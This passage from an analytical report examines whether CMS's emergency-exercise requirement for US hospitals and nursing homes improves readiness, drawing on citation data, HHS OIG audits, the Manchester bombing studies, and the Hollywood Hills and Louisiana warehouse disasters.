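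A hospital that missed an exercise but had a sound emergency plan would most likely receive a standard-level citation. It could stay in Medicare if it submitted an acceptable plan of correction, and CMS would ordinarily expect it to correct the problem within 60 days. A condition-level finding would be more likely if the hospital had no working emergency program. Even then, the hospital would keep its Medicare payments if it fixed the program before the termination date.

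"Immediate jeopardy" is harder still to apply to exercises. The term means that a failure has put people at risk of serious injury, harm, impairment or death and needs correction at once. In HHS OIG's eight-state report, the example is an Iowa nursing home that could not test its sprinkler system because of a leak. A CMS surveyor declared the situation serious, and staff began patrolling the building for smoke. A missed exercise may leave a hospital less ready for a fire, but it is hard to argue that it puts patients in immediate danger.

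Accreditation also shields hospitals from CMS enforcement. The accrediting organization judges them against its own standards and asks them for evidence that they have corrected any problems. CMS generally intervenes when a state validation survey or a complaint investigation finds condition-level problems. It can then place the hospital under the state agency's supervision until the hospital complies.

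CMS's published citation summaries and the inspector general's audits do not identify any hospital that lost Medicare payment for failing the exercise requirements, but they do not count terminations by cause, so such a case is possible. It is unlikely, because a hospital can usually correct the failure by scheduling an exercise and changing its procedures. For most hospitals, an E-0039 citation means the work of correcting it and the embarrassment of a finding on the record.

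Removal from Medicare is therefore a disproportionate penalty for a hospital that misses an exercise. Most hospitals would struggle to survive without Medicare, and their patients would suffer if they closed, so CMS can credibly threaten to remove a dangerous hospital, but much less credibly one with incomplete exercise records. Nursing homes face smaller penalties that CMS can use more freely. A missed exercise causes no immediate harm, so surveyors would normally grade it by its potential for harm. If they judged that potential to be more than minimal, CMS could impose a fine or other penalty without ending the home's participation.

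State agencies do not always follow through. HHS OIG's Iowa audit found that the state had not adequately followed up on deficiencies it had cited. HHS OIG's *Washington State Did Not Ensure That Selected Nursing Homes Complied* concluded that the state had not consistently identified deficiencies or taken enforcement action.

### CMS's citation figures for 2022 to 2024

In March 2026, CMS added the "top five" emergency preparedness deficiencies from its citation data to its *Health Care Provider Guidance* page. CMS says there that the rule covers 18 provider types. The eighteenth is the rural emergency hospital, which joined Medicare in 2023. The analysis behind the top five covers seven provider types from 2022 to 2024, according to the catalog entry for CMS and ASPR TRACIE's *Emergency Preparedness Deficiency Analysis Provider Resources* (2026). ASPR TRACIE, the health department's information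 service on emergency preparedness, puts the number of providers under the rule at more than 70,000.

HFM Magazine reported the main figures. Surveyors gave one or more emergency preparedness citations to 27.7 percent of the facilities they surveyed. Among hospitals, including psychiatric hospitals, the share was nearly 41 percent. Among critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 inpatient beds, it was 15.1 percent. The five requirements that surveyors cited most often at the two groups of hospitals were, in order:

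1. emergency power
2. testing of the emergency plan, meaning exercises
3. food, water and other basic supplies for patients and staff
4. the emergency plan and its regular review
5. the risk assessment and the needs of the patient population

Surveyors were thus about 2.7 times as likely to cite a hospital as a critical access hospital. According to HFM Magazine, both groups face the same emergency preparedness requirements and general survey interval, so the rules do not explain the gap. Critical access hospitals have fewer departments and simpler buildings, so there may be less to go wrong. Surveyors may also expect less of them. But the two groups of surveyed hospitals may not be comparable, depending on which hospitals CMS counted.

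HFM Magazine describes the denominator only as "surveyed" facilities and doesn't say whether they include hospitals inspected by an accrediting organization. Most routine accreditation visits are probably missing, because state surveyors use E-tags, whereas accreditors write up failures against their own standards. If CMS counted E-tags, its data would consist mainly of unaccredited hospitals, plus accredited hospitals that state surveyors visited for validation or because of a complaint.

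The 41 percent figure could overstate noncompliance if the dataset came mostly from hospitals without accreditation, because it would then overrepresent those that neither CMS nor the Joint Commission had required to hold exercises before the 2016 rule. Complaint and validation surveys could also raise the rate if state agencies used them for hospitals with known problems, or lower it if surveyors investigating a complaint did not look at emergency preparedness. The figure therefore does not show that two in five American hospitals break the rule.

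The rate is also a poor measure of how serious the failures were, because a hospital counts once whether surveyors cite it for one item or ten. Either a missing signature on a risk assessment or a generator that will not start could put a hospital among the 41 percent. State agencies also told HHS OIG that surveyors in different states apply different thresholds, so part of the variation may come from differences between surveyors.

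Citations for exercises, under tag E-0039, are ranked against other citations, but no rate is given. Surveyors cited emergency power more often. At most 41 percent of the surveyed hospitals received an E-0039 citation, and the share was that high only if every cited hospital received one. It could also be 30 percent or 10 percent and still fit the ranking. CMS records survey results by tag, so it should be able to calculate the rate.

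Exercises rank even higher among the failings of nursing homes. LeadingAge Ohio's *Survey Tip of the Week* (2026), a notice from an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, puts the testing requirement first in CMS's top five failings for nursing homes. Staff training, the other half of the rule's fourth part, is fifth. Nursing homes must review their plans every year and have fewer administrative staff than hospitals, which may make the paperwork harder to keep up with. The high ranking is consistent with what auditors had found when they visited nursing homes.

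### What auditors found in nursing homes

HHS OIG began unannounced visits to nursing homes in January 2018, two months after the rule's deadline. By November 2019 its auditors had visited 154 homes in eight states, reviewing emergency plans and looking for fire hazards. They found 2,233 deficiencies across 150 of the homes. Of these, 1,139 concerned emergency preparedness and the rest concerned fire safety and related matters. About a fifth of the emergency preparedness deficiencies, 245, concerned training and testing.

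| State | Site visits | Homes audited | Emergency preparedness deficiencies | Of these, training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January to April 2018 | 20 | 219 | 24 |
| Florida | July to November 2018 | 20 | 87 | 20 |
| Missouri | July to November 2018 | 20 | 149 | 46 |
| California | September to December 2018 | 19 | 188 | 28 |
| Illinois | October to December 2018 | 15 | 184 | 29 |
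| North Carolina | December 2018 to May 2019 | 20 | 124 | 35 |
| Texas | February to May 2019 | 20 | 55 | 28 |
| Iowa | July to November 2019 | 20 | 133 | 35 |
| Total | | 154 | 1,139 | 245 |

Auditors found 24 training and testing deficiencies in New York in the rule's first months, and 35 in the same number of homes in Iowa more than a year later. These figures do not fit well with the explanation that the early visits caught homes still getting used to the rule. But the auditors visited different homes in each state, so the figures cannot establish a trend.

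HHS OIG blamed poor oversight by managers, staff turnover, inadequate oversight by the state agencies, and the lack of mandatory standardized fire safety training. Turnover matters particularly for exercises because if the administrator who arranged last year's exercise leaves, the successor may not know that another is due or where the last one's records are.

HHS OIG did not choose the audited homes at random. It picked 15 to 20 in each state based on several factors, including how many high-risk deficiencies they had already received. CMS argued that the results therefore could not be used to judge compliance among nursing homes overall, though they did show persistent problems at some low performers. CMS was right about the sampling, so the 97 percent of audited homes with a deficiency is not an estimate for the country's 15,600 nursing homes. That figure also includes homes whose only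 deficiencies concerned fire safety.

A separate HHS OIG audit of emergency power suggests that high failure rates extend beyond nursing homes with bad records. HHS OIG found deficiencies in the emergency power systems of 72 out of 100 sampled homes, and estimated from them that 73 percent of homes nationwide had inadequate or unreliable systems. This finding is firmer than most because auditors can inspect a generator. The finding does not cover exercises, and HHS OIG's nursing home audits include no equivalent national estimate for E-0039.

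Later state audits, which also covered infection control, again found deficiencies at every nursing home visited. The number of emergency preparedness deficiencies varied widely. Auditors found 155 at 20 homes in Washington in late 2022. At about the same time, they found 16 at 20 homes in Oklahoma, according to HHS OIG's *Oklahoma Could Better Ensure That Nursing Homes Comply With Federal Requirements*. A Massachusetts audit found 57 at 20 homes, according to *OIG Reveals Nursing Homes Challenged with Life Safety and Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hall Render.

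The tenfold difference between Washington's and Oklahoma's deficiency counts is not a reliable measure of how much their homes differed in preparedness. Auditors in both states chose homes partly for their past deficiencies, and different audit teams may have split the same problem into more or fewer items. In North Carolina, for example, auditors counted 24 deficiencies at seven homes whose communication plans lacked various names and contact details. Oklahoma's low count also does not reflect unusually close supervision, because the state had too few resources to survey all its nursing homes as CMS required.

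Official compliance looks much better than these audits suggest. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Reported Wide-Ranging Challenges Preparing for Public Health Emergencies* (2023) reported that most homes met the federal emergency preparedness requirements. Yet an estimated 77 percent of homes in areas at greater risk of natural disasters reported difficulties with preparedness in June 2022. Their most common concerns were having enough staff in an emergency and transporting residents in an evacuation. A home can satisfy a surveyor on both points with a written procedure even if its managers doubt that night staff will come in or that the bus company will respond.

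### Did the provider skip the exercise, lose the records or ignore the lessons?

An E-0039 citation can result from very different failures. A nursing home may be cited for never holding an exercise, for holding one without keeping a record, or for leaving its plan unchanged after a recorded exercise exposed a problem. Staff went without practice only in the first case, but in the third the home remained exposed to a problem it knew about.

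HHS OIG's North Carolina audit comes closest to separating them. Its auditors visited 20 homes between December 2018 and May 2019 and found training or testing deficiencies at 14. HHS OIG's *North Carolina Nursing Home Compliance With Life Safety* breaks the 35 deficiencies down as follows:

| Deficiency | Homes |
|---|---|
| Did not conduct a second exercise | 9 |
| Did not analyze exercises | 9 |
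| Did not conduct a full-scale exercise | 5 |
| Did not provide annual training | 5 |
| Did not update the training plan annually | 4 |
| Had no training and testing program | 2 |
| Did not document initial training | 1 |

Exercises account for 23 of the 35. Homes missed the second exercise more often, although it was the easier of the two because a tabletop discussion would have been enough. This suggests that cost was not the only obstacle. Some homes may not have known they had to run a second exercise, or may have forgotten it after the community event.

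Some of the homes may also have had trouble finding partners. North Carolina's regional health care coalitions offered training and exercises, but the homes that auditors visited did not mention the coalitions and appeared unaware of them. No law required the state survey agency to tell county emergency managers about the deficiencies it found, and it did not, so a county planning an exercise would not have learned from the agency which nursing homes had missed the last one.

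Even this breakdown does not fully separate missing exercises from missing records. Auditors visited over a few months and had to reconstruct the previous year from documents and interviews. If a home had held a tabletop discussion but thrown away the attendance sheet, the auditors might well have recorded that it held no second exercise. National figures do not separate the two at all. HFM Magazine interprets the hospital citations as evidence that organizations struggle both to conduct exercises and to keep records, but it gives no figures for either.

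The third failure, ignoring the lessons, is the least visible. The auditors found nine homes that had not analyzed their exercises and so had no formal way to learn from them. They did not report how many of the other homes had identified a problem and not acted on it. To find out, a surveyor would have to read a home's analysis and check whether the plan was changed to address each problem. Under CMS's procedures, surveyors ask for the analysis and for evidence of updates, but are not instructed to compare them.

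| What happened | What an inspector is likely to find | What the citation data can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The provider held no exercise | No exercise records | That proof of an exercise is missing |
| The provider held an exercise but did not document it | No exercise records, though staff may remember it | That proof of an exercise is missing |
| The provider documented an exercise but ignored its lessons | Complete records and an unchanged plan | Usually nothing, unless the inspector compares the analysis with the plan |

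The data therefore probably overstate how many providers gave their staff no practice, because some of those cited had held exercises and lost the paperwork. They probably also understate how many failed to learn from exercises, because a provider with complete files can pass while the same fault recurs each year. The published figures don't show how large either error is.

Auditors who read the emergency plans found that a complete file can mean little. Many homes in the eight states had copied generic templates without adapting them. Several plans contained the same phrase about "a rigorously maintained generator", including one from a home that had no generator. An exercise report could just as easily be copied from a template, with the date and names filled in.

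HHS OIG suggested that CMS could tell surveyors to make sure every gap found in an exercise leads to a documented update. Surveyors would then catch a hospital that discovers its evacuation chairs do not fit the stairwell and changes nothing. But a hospital could still satisfy them by adding a line to its plan telling staff to use another stairwell, without ever checking whether the chairs fit there, because the regulation does not require hospitals to test their corrections.

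## Do required exercises make providers respond better in real emergencies?

Emergency exercises teach staff what is in their plans, reveal faults in those plans, and probably improve some real responses. The best evidence on real responses comes from Manchester, England, where health workers rehearsed a mass-casualty attack two months before a bomber killed 22 people at a concert. Researchers know much less about whether requiring exercises by law adds any benefit. Compliance does not guarantee a safe response. In 2021, seven Louisiana nursing homes with clean inspection records sent 843 residents to an unfit warehouse.

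### Three questions and the evidence each needs

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What researchers might measure at a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Do exercises improve knowledge and plans? | Tests of staff and checks of plans before an exercise, soon after it and again months later | Whether night staff know who orders an evacuation |
| Do exercises improve real responses? | A comparison of similar providers, with and without recent exercises, in the same kind of emergency | How long staff take to move patients off a flooded ward |
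| Does a legal duty to exercise add anything? | A comparison of providers before and after the duty began, alongside others whose duties did not change | Whether hospitals that started exercising because of the rule improved more than hospitals that already exercised |

Exercises may teach staff the plan without improving their response to a real emergency. Nurses can leave a tabletop exercise knowing who orders an evacuation and still fail to get patients down the stairs. Exercises may also work well at hospitals that want to hold them but achieve little at hospitals that hold them only to satisfy CMS, so evidence from voluntary exercises may not apply to required ones.

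### What staff and organizations learn

Researchers have studied the first question most, though rarely in depth. Skryabina et al.'s 2017 review, *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, examined 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States. Participants reported that they felt better prepared and had a clearer understanding of their own and their partners' roles. Organizations most often reported that exercises had revealed gaps in their plans and procedures and let them share lessons. The reviewers could not tell whether the individual improvements lasted or led to better responses, because few studies had tracked the effects in daily work or a real emergency.

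Much of this evidence consists of participants' opinions at the end of an exercise. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, which describes tabletop exercises in four countries, is typical. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 percent of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but people who have just spent a day on an interesting exercise with friendly colleagues would probably say so even if they were no better prepared.

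Newer research has not solved the problem. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on how public health agencies could run better exercises. It found 15 relevant studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Many of the studies' recommendations were organizers' reflections on exercises they had designed. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. One study surveyed participants again one month and six months after a tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children, the kind of follow-up needed to find out whether learning lasts.

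The type of exercise seems to matter, though the most expensive type may not always be necessary. Exercises in which people act under time pressure have exposed errors that discussions missed. But *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers emergency preparedness* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that cheaper simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. In the Emergo Train System, staff move magnetic figures of patients around whiteboards in real time. A hospital can use it to learn that it has too few operating rooms for the casualties it expects, without hiring volunteers or blocking its ambulance bay. But its staff would not practice moving patients through the building.

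Real responses are harder to study because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014) notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data for comparing the programs it funded. With so few events, statistics were of limited use for finding out which preparations led to better responses.

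### The Manchester Arena bombing

Researchers had an unusual opportunity in Manchester, where two exercises closely resembled the attack that followed. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) examines how those exercises affected health workers' response. Earlier studies had covered events such as the medical response to the Paris attacks and a hospital system's response to a hurricane, but Skryabina and colleagues considered them fairly descriptive and weak in method.

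The first exercise, Elsa, was a one-day tabletop exercise on March 22, 2017. In it, 108 people, mainly senior commanders, discussed two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties, using a new plan that fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would take. A week later, the second exercise, Socrates, used the Emergo Train System to test the plan in real time against a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On May 22, a suicide bomber attacked the crowd leaving Manchester Arena, killing 22 people. Another 116 needed medical treatment.

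Between August and December 2017, the researchers got survey responses from 86 health workers, all but seven of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in an exercise and 50 had not. The two groups were similar in age, experience and role. The table shows some of the results, with ratings as averages.

| What respondents reported | Took part in an exercise | Did not take part | Statistically significant difference? |
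|---|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 | Yes |
| How effective their own response was | 4.06 | 3.94 | No |
| Their main role was clear | 92% | 90% | No |
| How well their organization handled command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | No |
| How well their organization communicated internally | 3.86 | 4.00 | No |
| They had practiced their major incident plan in the past three years | 89% | 46% | Yes |
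| They understood how their organization would address the plan's limitations | 89% | 62% | Yes |

People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained and knew more about their plans, but they did not rate the response itself as better. The researchers compared 18 perceptions of training and performance, and only the rating of personal training differed significantly between the groups.

The exercises may still have affected performance. With so few respondents, the results are compatible with participants rating themselves anywhere from slightly lower to almost half a point higher than non-participants. The effects may also have spread to staff who missed the exercises. Interviewees described such colleagues relying on those who had attended. If a surgeon who took part in Socrates spent the night guiding three colleagues who had not, all four may have performed better, and comparing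 the surgeon with the other three would miss the benefit.

The interviews are better evidence that the exercises helped. The researchers spoke to 21 people who had responded to the bombing, 13 of whom had attended at least one exercise. Some traced specific decisions to the Socrates exercise. The plan for distributing casualties was still being developed in May, but managers used it on the night of the bombing because the exercise had persuaded them that hospitals could cope with the numbers the plan assigned them. One interviewee said ambulance controllers did not have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take, because the hospitals already knew.

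Others described smaller changes. One said the exercise had taught them to keep operating room space free for head injuries, which changed which patients they chose for surgery. Another said a problem in the exercise had led to a new arrangement for blood transfusions. Staff also recognized people they had met at Socrates and knew what those people could do. These accounts are more convincing than a general feeling of readiness because each connects something learned in the exercise to something done differently that night.

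Participants in the real-time exercise, Socrates, were also more likely than those in the tabletop, Elsa, to say the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond (86 percent against 38 percent). The comparison covers 28 and 13 people, some of whom had attended both exercises, so it is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, hospitals probably gain less when they choose a tabletop discussion for their second yearly exercise.

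Skryabina and colleagues overstate their case in calling the study "strong objective evidence". They relied on health workers' own accounts of their performance, given months afterwards. They did not compare deaths, treatment times or errors between hospitals that had held exercises and hospitals that had not. People who valued the exercises may have been more willing to answer the survey. Three of the researchers worked in Public Health England's emergency response department at the time of the exercises, though not on the teams that delivered them.

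The researchers assessed the exercises on four levels often used to evaluate training: whether participants valued the training, what they learned, how their behavior changed, and what results followed. They concluded the exercises succeeded on all four. The evidence is good for the first two levels and reasonable for the third. The evidence for the fourth depends on interviewees' belief that the changes saved lives.

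It is also unclear how far the findings apply to a hospital that exercises once or twice a year. In Manchester, the lessons were two months old and the scenario was very close to the real attack. One interviewee, who had panicked briefly before finding a card listing the steps for their role, did not know whether they would have coped as well six months after the exercise. If an American hospital holds its main exercise once a year, a randomly timed emergency would come, on average, six months after the most recent exercise. The emergency might also be a flood when the exercise was about a cyberattack.

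### Do organizations correct what exercises reveal?

An exercise can improve a response even if nobody changes the plan, because the participants have practiced. The lasting benefit depends on correcting the faults the exercise reveals. After-action reports are meant to lead to those corrections, and the evidence on whether organizations act on them is discouraging but incomplete.

Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012) reviewed after-action reports on real incidents from a national database of lessons learned. According to ASPR TRACIE, they identified common problem areas and suggested using them to set objectives for future exercises. Skryabina and colleagues, citing this review, argue that the same lessons recur after exercises and real incidents because organizations often fail to turn them into improvements.

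Similar problems across many reports don't by themselves prove that organizations fail to learn. If 50 hospitals each report a radio failure once, the database contains 50 similar reports even if every hospital then repaired its radios. To show a failure to learn, researchers would need to follow the same hospitals from one report to the next and check which corrective actions they had completed. The 2017 review found very little long-term evidence of this kind.

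Six years after its study of the 2004 and 2005 hurricanes, HHS OIG published a follow-up on disasters from 2007 to 2010, *Gaps Continue To Exist in Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response During Disasters* (2012). It covered the same type of provider, though not necessarily the same homes. According to a later HHS OIG summary, the follow-up again found unreliable transport contracts, along with plans that lacked relevant information and poor collaboration with local emergency managers. Over the same period, the shares of homes that met the federal requirements for emergency plans and training had fallen. A critical national report and new CMS checklists had evidently not been enough to correct the problems.

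Organizations also tend to correct the immediate fault without asking what caused it. Suppose staff miss an evacuation call because a phone list is old. Researchers call updating the list single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking why nobody had kept the list current, and perhaps linking it to the payroll system so that it updates whenever someone joins or leaves. In Manchester, Skryabina and colleagues clearly saw single-loop learning but found less sign of double-loop learning.

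Even simple corrections can matter. Four of the interviewees discussed fixing problems in the weeks between the exercises and the bombing. One recalled correcting "a few very basic, easy to fix niggles" in the supply of blood, so that staff could concentrate on getting it to patients. It helped that the exercise was recent and that the people who found the faults could fix them. A hospital whose corrections depend on next year's budget may take much longer.

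### Has anyone tested the effect of the 2016 rule?

The studies from Manchester and elsewhere compare people or describe exercises, but none compares providers before and after CMS made exercises compulsory. Skryabina et al. published their review before the rule's deadline, and none of the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues selected evaluates the rule. Chambers and colleagues excluded exercises held purely within health care facilities, so their review could have missed a study of the rule's effect on hospitals. The Manchester studies can't show the effect of a requirement either, because England's health service also requires hospitals to hold exercises, and that duty covered both the staff who attended Elsa and Socrates and those who did not.

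Researchers could have used the rule as a natural experiment, because the duty to exercise was new mainly for hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation. Suppose that before the rule, accredited hospitals took an average of 60 minutes to restore normal care after a power failure and unaccredited hospitals took 80. If the averages afterwards were 55 and 65 minutes, unaccredited hospitals would have improved by 15 minutes and accredited ones by 5. Researchers could credit the rule with the 10-minute difference if nothing else had affected the two groups differently.

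Researchers would still not know how much of the improvement came from exercises, since the rule's planning, communication and training requirements began on the same date. It would also be hard to isolate the effect of exercises using the 2019 changes, when CMS halved the number required for outpatient providers and left it unchanged for inpatient ones. CMS reduced plan reviews and training at the same time, and COVID-19 disrupted health care a few months later.

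Comparing hospitals by how often they hold exercises would be misleading too. Because a real emergency can excuse the next main exercise, hospitals with frequent emergencies can hold fewer exercises and still have more experienced staff. If those hospitals responded best to the next hurricane, exercises would look useless or even harmful. Researchers would have to account for each hospital's recent emergencies. They would also need data on response times or patient outcomes, which hospitals do not have to report to CMS under the exercise requirement.

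Without such a study, the most visible test of the rule is how providers perform in disasters. Investigators study the providers that failed, so their reports are a poor sample. After the 2017 hurricanes in Texas and Florida, Senate investigators noted that most nursing homes and assisted-living facilities that kept their residents in place did so without incident. Still, a detailed account of a failure can show whether an exercise could have prevented it.

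### Hollywood Hills, 2017

On the afternoon of September 10, 2017, Hurricane Irma cut power to the air conditioning at the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home in Broward County, Florida, but managers kept the residents in the building. The temperature reached an estimated 99°F or more. Twelve residents died of complications from the heat, seven of them within six and a half hours on the morning of September 13. The county medical examiner ruled the deaths homicides. These details come from *Sheltering in Danger* (2018), an investigation by the Senate Finance Committee's minority staff.

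Federal rules already required the home to have a written emergency plan and train its staff, but the 2016 rule's exercise requirement did not take effect for another two months. The Senate investigators found deficiencies in the home's plan. It is unclear whether its staff had ever rehearsed a long loss of cooling, so the deaths cannot be blamed on a lack of exercises.

A good exercise might have exposed failures like those during the storm. Staff had a hospital next door but improvised with portable coolers, which made conditions worse, and managers did not recognize how dangerous prolonged heat was for frail people. A facilitator could have described the third day without air conditioning and asked at what temperature staff would move the residents, who would give the order and where the residents would go. A drill with the coolers might have shown that they did not work as intended. But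 a routine hurricane exercise that ended when the wind dropped would have missed these problems.

People disagreed about whether the new rule would have helped. It required nursing homes to have alternative energy sources to maintain safe temperatures. KFF Health News' *After Tragedy At Fla. Nursing Home, Advocates Say New Rule Protecting Residents Doesn't Go Far Enough* reported criticism that this requirement was too vague and would not necessarily have prevented the deaths. The Senate investigators also found major gaps in CMS's approach. Sloan (2018), in *LeadingAge Statement from president and CEO Katie Smith Sloan*, defended the rule on behalf of LeadingAge, the association of nonprofit providers. She agreed that the deaths should never have happened but described the new specifications as very detailed.

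Critics quoted by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, welcomed the rule but expected it to have little effect without tough enforcement and routine testing. Their prediction could be checked four years later, when Hurricane Ida struck.

### The Louisiana warehouse, 2021

Seven Louisiana nursing homes, all owned by Bob Dean, evacuated their residents to a warehouse he also owned in the town of Independence before Hurricane Ida reached land on August 29, 2021. The state moved everyone out on September 2. Seven residents had died, and Chief Healthcare Executive's *Louisiana Health Officer Shutters Nursing Homes That Sent Patients to Warehouse, Where 7 Died* reported that the state attributed five of the deaths to the storm.

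The homes had evacuation plans and had sent them to the authorities on time. All seven named the warehouse as an evacuation site, but the New Orleans television station WWL-TV found that their plans put its capacity at anywhere from 150 to 750 people. *Louisiana Department of Health aware of plans for nursing homes to use* (Murphy, 2021) reports that documents obtained by CNN gave a capacity of 700 beds, while the homes were licensed to hold more than 1,000 residents between them. It also reports that the state fire marshal had cleared the building only for storage.

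Each home's plan looked more plausible on its own, and the problem became obvious only if someone added up the residents of all seven homes. The 843 evacuees averaged about 120 per home, so a typical home's residents would have fit in the warehouse even at its lowest stated capacity.

Nobody with the power to stop the plan seems to have done so. Local officials reviewed the homes' plans but could only suggest changes, and they had suggested none. A state committee set up after Hurricane Katrina to examine nursing homes' emergency plans had been inactive for years. The Louisiana Department of Health's *Nursing Homes Evacuations and Emergency Preparedness Plans* says the department does not approve plans. The department checks that yearly summaries contain the required elements, and inspectors review the full plans when they visit.

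Inspectors checked the exercise requirement in a similar way. On the Louisiana Department of Health's *Survey Criteria for Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness Plans*, a checklist revised four months before Hurricane Ida, they marked yes or no for whether a home had documented two exercises in the past year and filled in the dates. The checklist was more lenient than the federal rule it quotes. It let one large emergency count as both exercises, while CMS excused a home only from the main one. A home that had activated its plan for COVID-19 could therefore have passed without rehearsing an evacuation or anything else that year.

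It is unclear what the seven homes had practiced. Their clean inspections suggest that they had shown acceptable records, but those records would not establish that anyone had practiced moving residents to the warehouse, or that all seven homes had practiced together.

At the warehouse, hundreds of residents lay on mattresses on the floor while the generator cut in and out. Dean moved people out of one of the three buildings because he feared the wind would destroy it. When water entered a second building, staff crowded everyone into the third. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that authorities found some residents without food or clean clothes. People at the site called 911 at least 30 times, including for heart attacks and seizures.

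Louisiana's health secretary said that the homes had "clearly failed to execute" their plans, and the state revoked their licenses. Dean, the owner, appealed, arguing that his workers had followed the plans submitted to officials. The homes had passed inspection either with dangerous plans, if Dean was right, or with plans they could not carry out, if the state was right.

An exercise involving all seven homes could have exposed the lack of space before the evacuation, since the administrators would only have had to say how many residents each was bringing. An exercise at a single home could have missed the problem, and CMS accepts a single-home exercise when no community exercise is accessible. Sarah Babcock, an official in Jefferson Parish, told CNN that the same site appearing in several plans would be "a red flag", though she did not remember reviewing these homes' documents.

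Finding the problem in an exercise might not have been enough, because an exercise cannot make an owner buy more toilets or a better generator, and this owner already had reason to know about the problem. Chief Healthcare Executive reported that state officials had previously cited Dean for evacuating patients to another inadequate building that he owned. The federal government later alleged that he had diverted money meant for preparing an evacuation site into his own accounts. He and his companies agreed to an $8.2 million judgment to resolve those and related allegations, according to *Bob Dean Jr. and Affiliated Corporate Entities Agree to $8.2M Consent Judgment*, a statement from the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG). In its lawsuit, the government also alleged that he had sold two other evacuation sites, leaving only the warehouse, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

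The Louisiana Department of Health lists 27 nursing homes that evacuated before Ida, including these seven, all under the same federal rule. Comparing the exercise records of the seven with those of the other 20 would test the rule better than looking at the warehouse alone. If the seven had held the same kinds of exercises as the others, the difference in outcomes probably came from the owner and the site. If the others had rehearsed real evacuations with their host facilities and the seven had not, exercises would deserve more of the credit.

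### Readiness or paperwork?

Critics of emergency planning argue that requirements like CMS's mainly produce documents. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that organizations write for disasters they cannot really control. These plans reassure regulators and the public whether or not anyone could carry them out. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later extended the idea to the "lessons learned" reports that follow disasters.

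The argument applies to exercises even if everyone involved is honest. Inspectors can quickly check a date and a signature, but it is hard for them to judge whether a hospital would cope with a flood. Managers with little time therefore work on what inspectors will check. They also have a reason to choose an easy scenario. An exercise that reveals ten faults leaves the hospital with ten problems to correct and a written record that it knew about them, whereas one that goes well satisfies the same requirement and leaves neither. The hospital then passes its inspection, and its leaders may believe it is better prepared than it is.

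The critics can also question how far the Manchester evidence applies to compulsory exercises. The people who ran Elsa and Socrates wanted to test a new plan, and they chose a hard scenario. A legal requirement has the most effect on providers that would otherwise run no exercises, and these may be the least interested in finding their own faults. Exercises may therefore help them less than they help willing participants, or not at all.

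The Louisiana evacuation strongly supports part of this argument. Seven homes had the required documents and clean inspections, yet their residents suffered terribly. Even a perfect inspection record would not cover everything a home needs to do. HHS OIG identified 49 preparedness activities that CMS's requirements do not spell out and that can be difficult even for homes that comply. But the evacuation is much weaker evidence that exercises themselves are useless, since it is not known whether the homes had ever held a serious one.

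Defenders of compulsory exercises can reply that even a modest exercise has benefits that do not depend on the report. It brings together people who rarely meet; one Manchester interviewee said that in a huge hospital many staff had never seen each other and had no idea what others did. It also exposes simple faults, such as a missing key or a phone number that no longer works, which staff can correct the same week. A manager who organizes an exercise only to satisfy CMS may still discover that the blood bank and the emergency department have different ideas about who is responsible for ordering more blood. Health workers may benefit particularly, because they practice for disasters much less often than police officers or firefighters.

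Documents can also help if staff have practiced with them. The interviewee who panicked in Manchester recovered by following a card prepared in advance, which was familiar from training. Rebecca Rouse, an emergency specialist at Tulane University who discussed the Louisiana evacuation with WWL-TV, described writing plans and putting them in a drawer as the most basic level of preparedness. Her advice was to "test them for failure", for example by checking whether every facility in town relies on the same ambulance company.

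On present evidence, the defenders are probably right that exercises improve emergency responses, since the Manchester interviews give believable examples of practice changing decisions. The critics also seem right that inspections can miss serious problems. In Louisiana, inspectors accepted a plan that failed as soon as several homes used it at once. A mandate is most likely to help a provider that has never run an exercise but whose managers are willing to fix the problems they find. It is least likely to help where safety depends on spending that the owner refuses to make. In those cases, a regulator has to inspect the building or the generator itself.

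## What does the requirement cost, and why has CMS loosened it?

In 2016, CMS estimated that the whole emergency preparedness rule would cost providers $373 million in the first year and about $25 million in each later year. These totals cover plans, procedures and training as well as exercises. In 2019, CMS halved the number of exercises for outpatient providers as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. It kept two a year for hospitals and most other inpatient providers, whose patients may be unable to get themselves to safety. CMS proposed further cuts in November 2026. For hospitals, the main cuts would end certain staff training, which is separate from the exercise requirement.

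### CMS's 2016 estimates

The 2016 totals appear in *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2016), a report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks whether agencies followed the legal steps for issuing major rules. The first year cost the most because many providers had to write emergency plans and procedures from scratch. CMS also spread the cost over 2016 to 2020, which gave $104 million a year at a discount rate of 7 percent, or $99 million at 3 percent.

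Paperwork seems to account for most of the first-year cost. CMS expected the paperwork to take 3,089,505 hours and cost $279.7 million, or about $91 an hour. If all of that fell in the first year, about $93 million of that year's cost was left for everything else, including any staff time spent on exercises.

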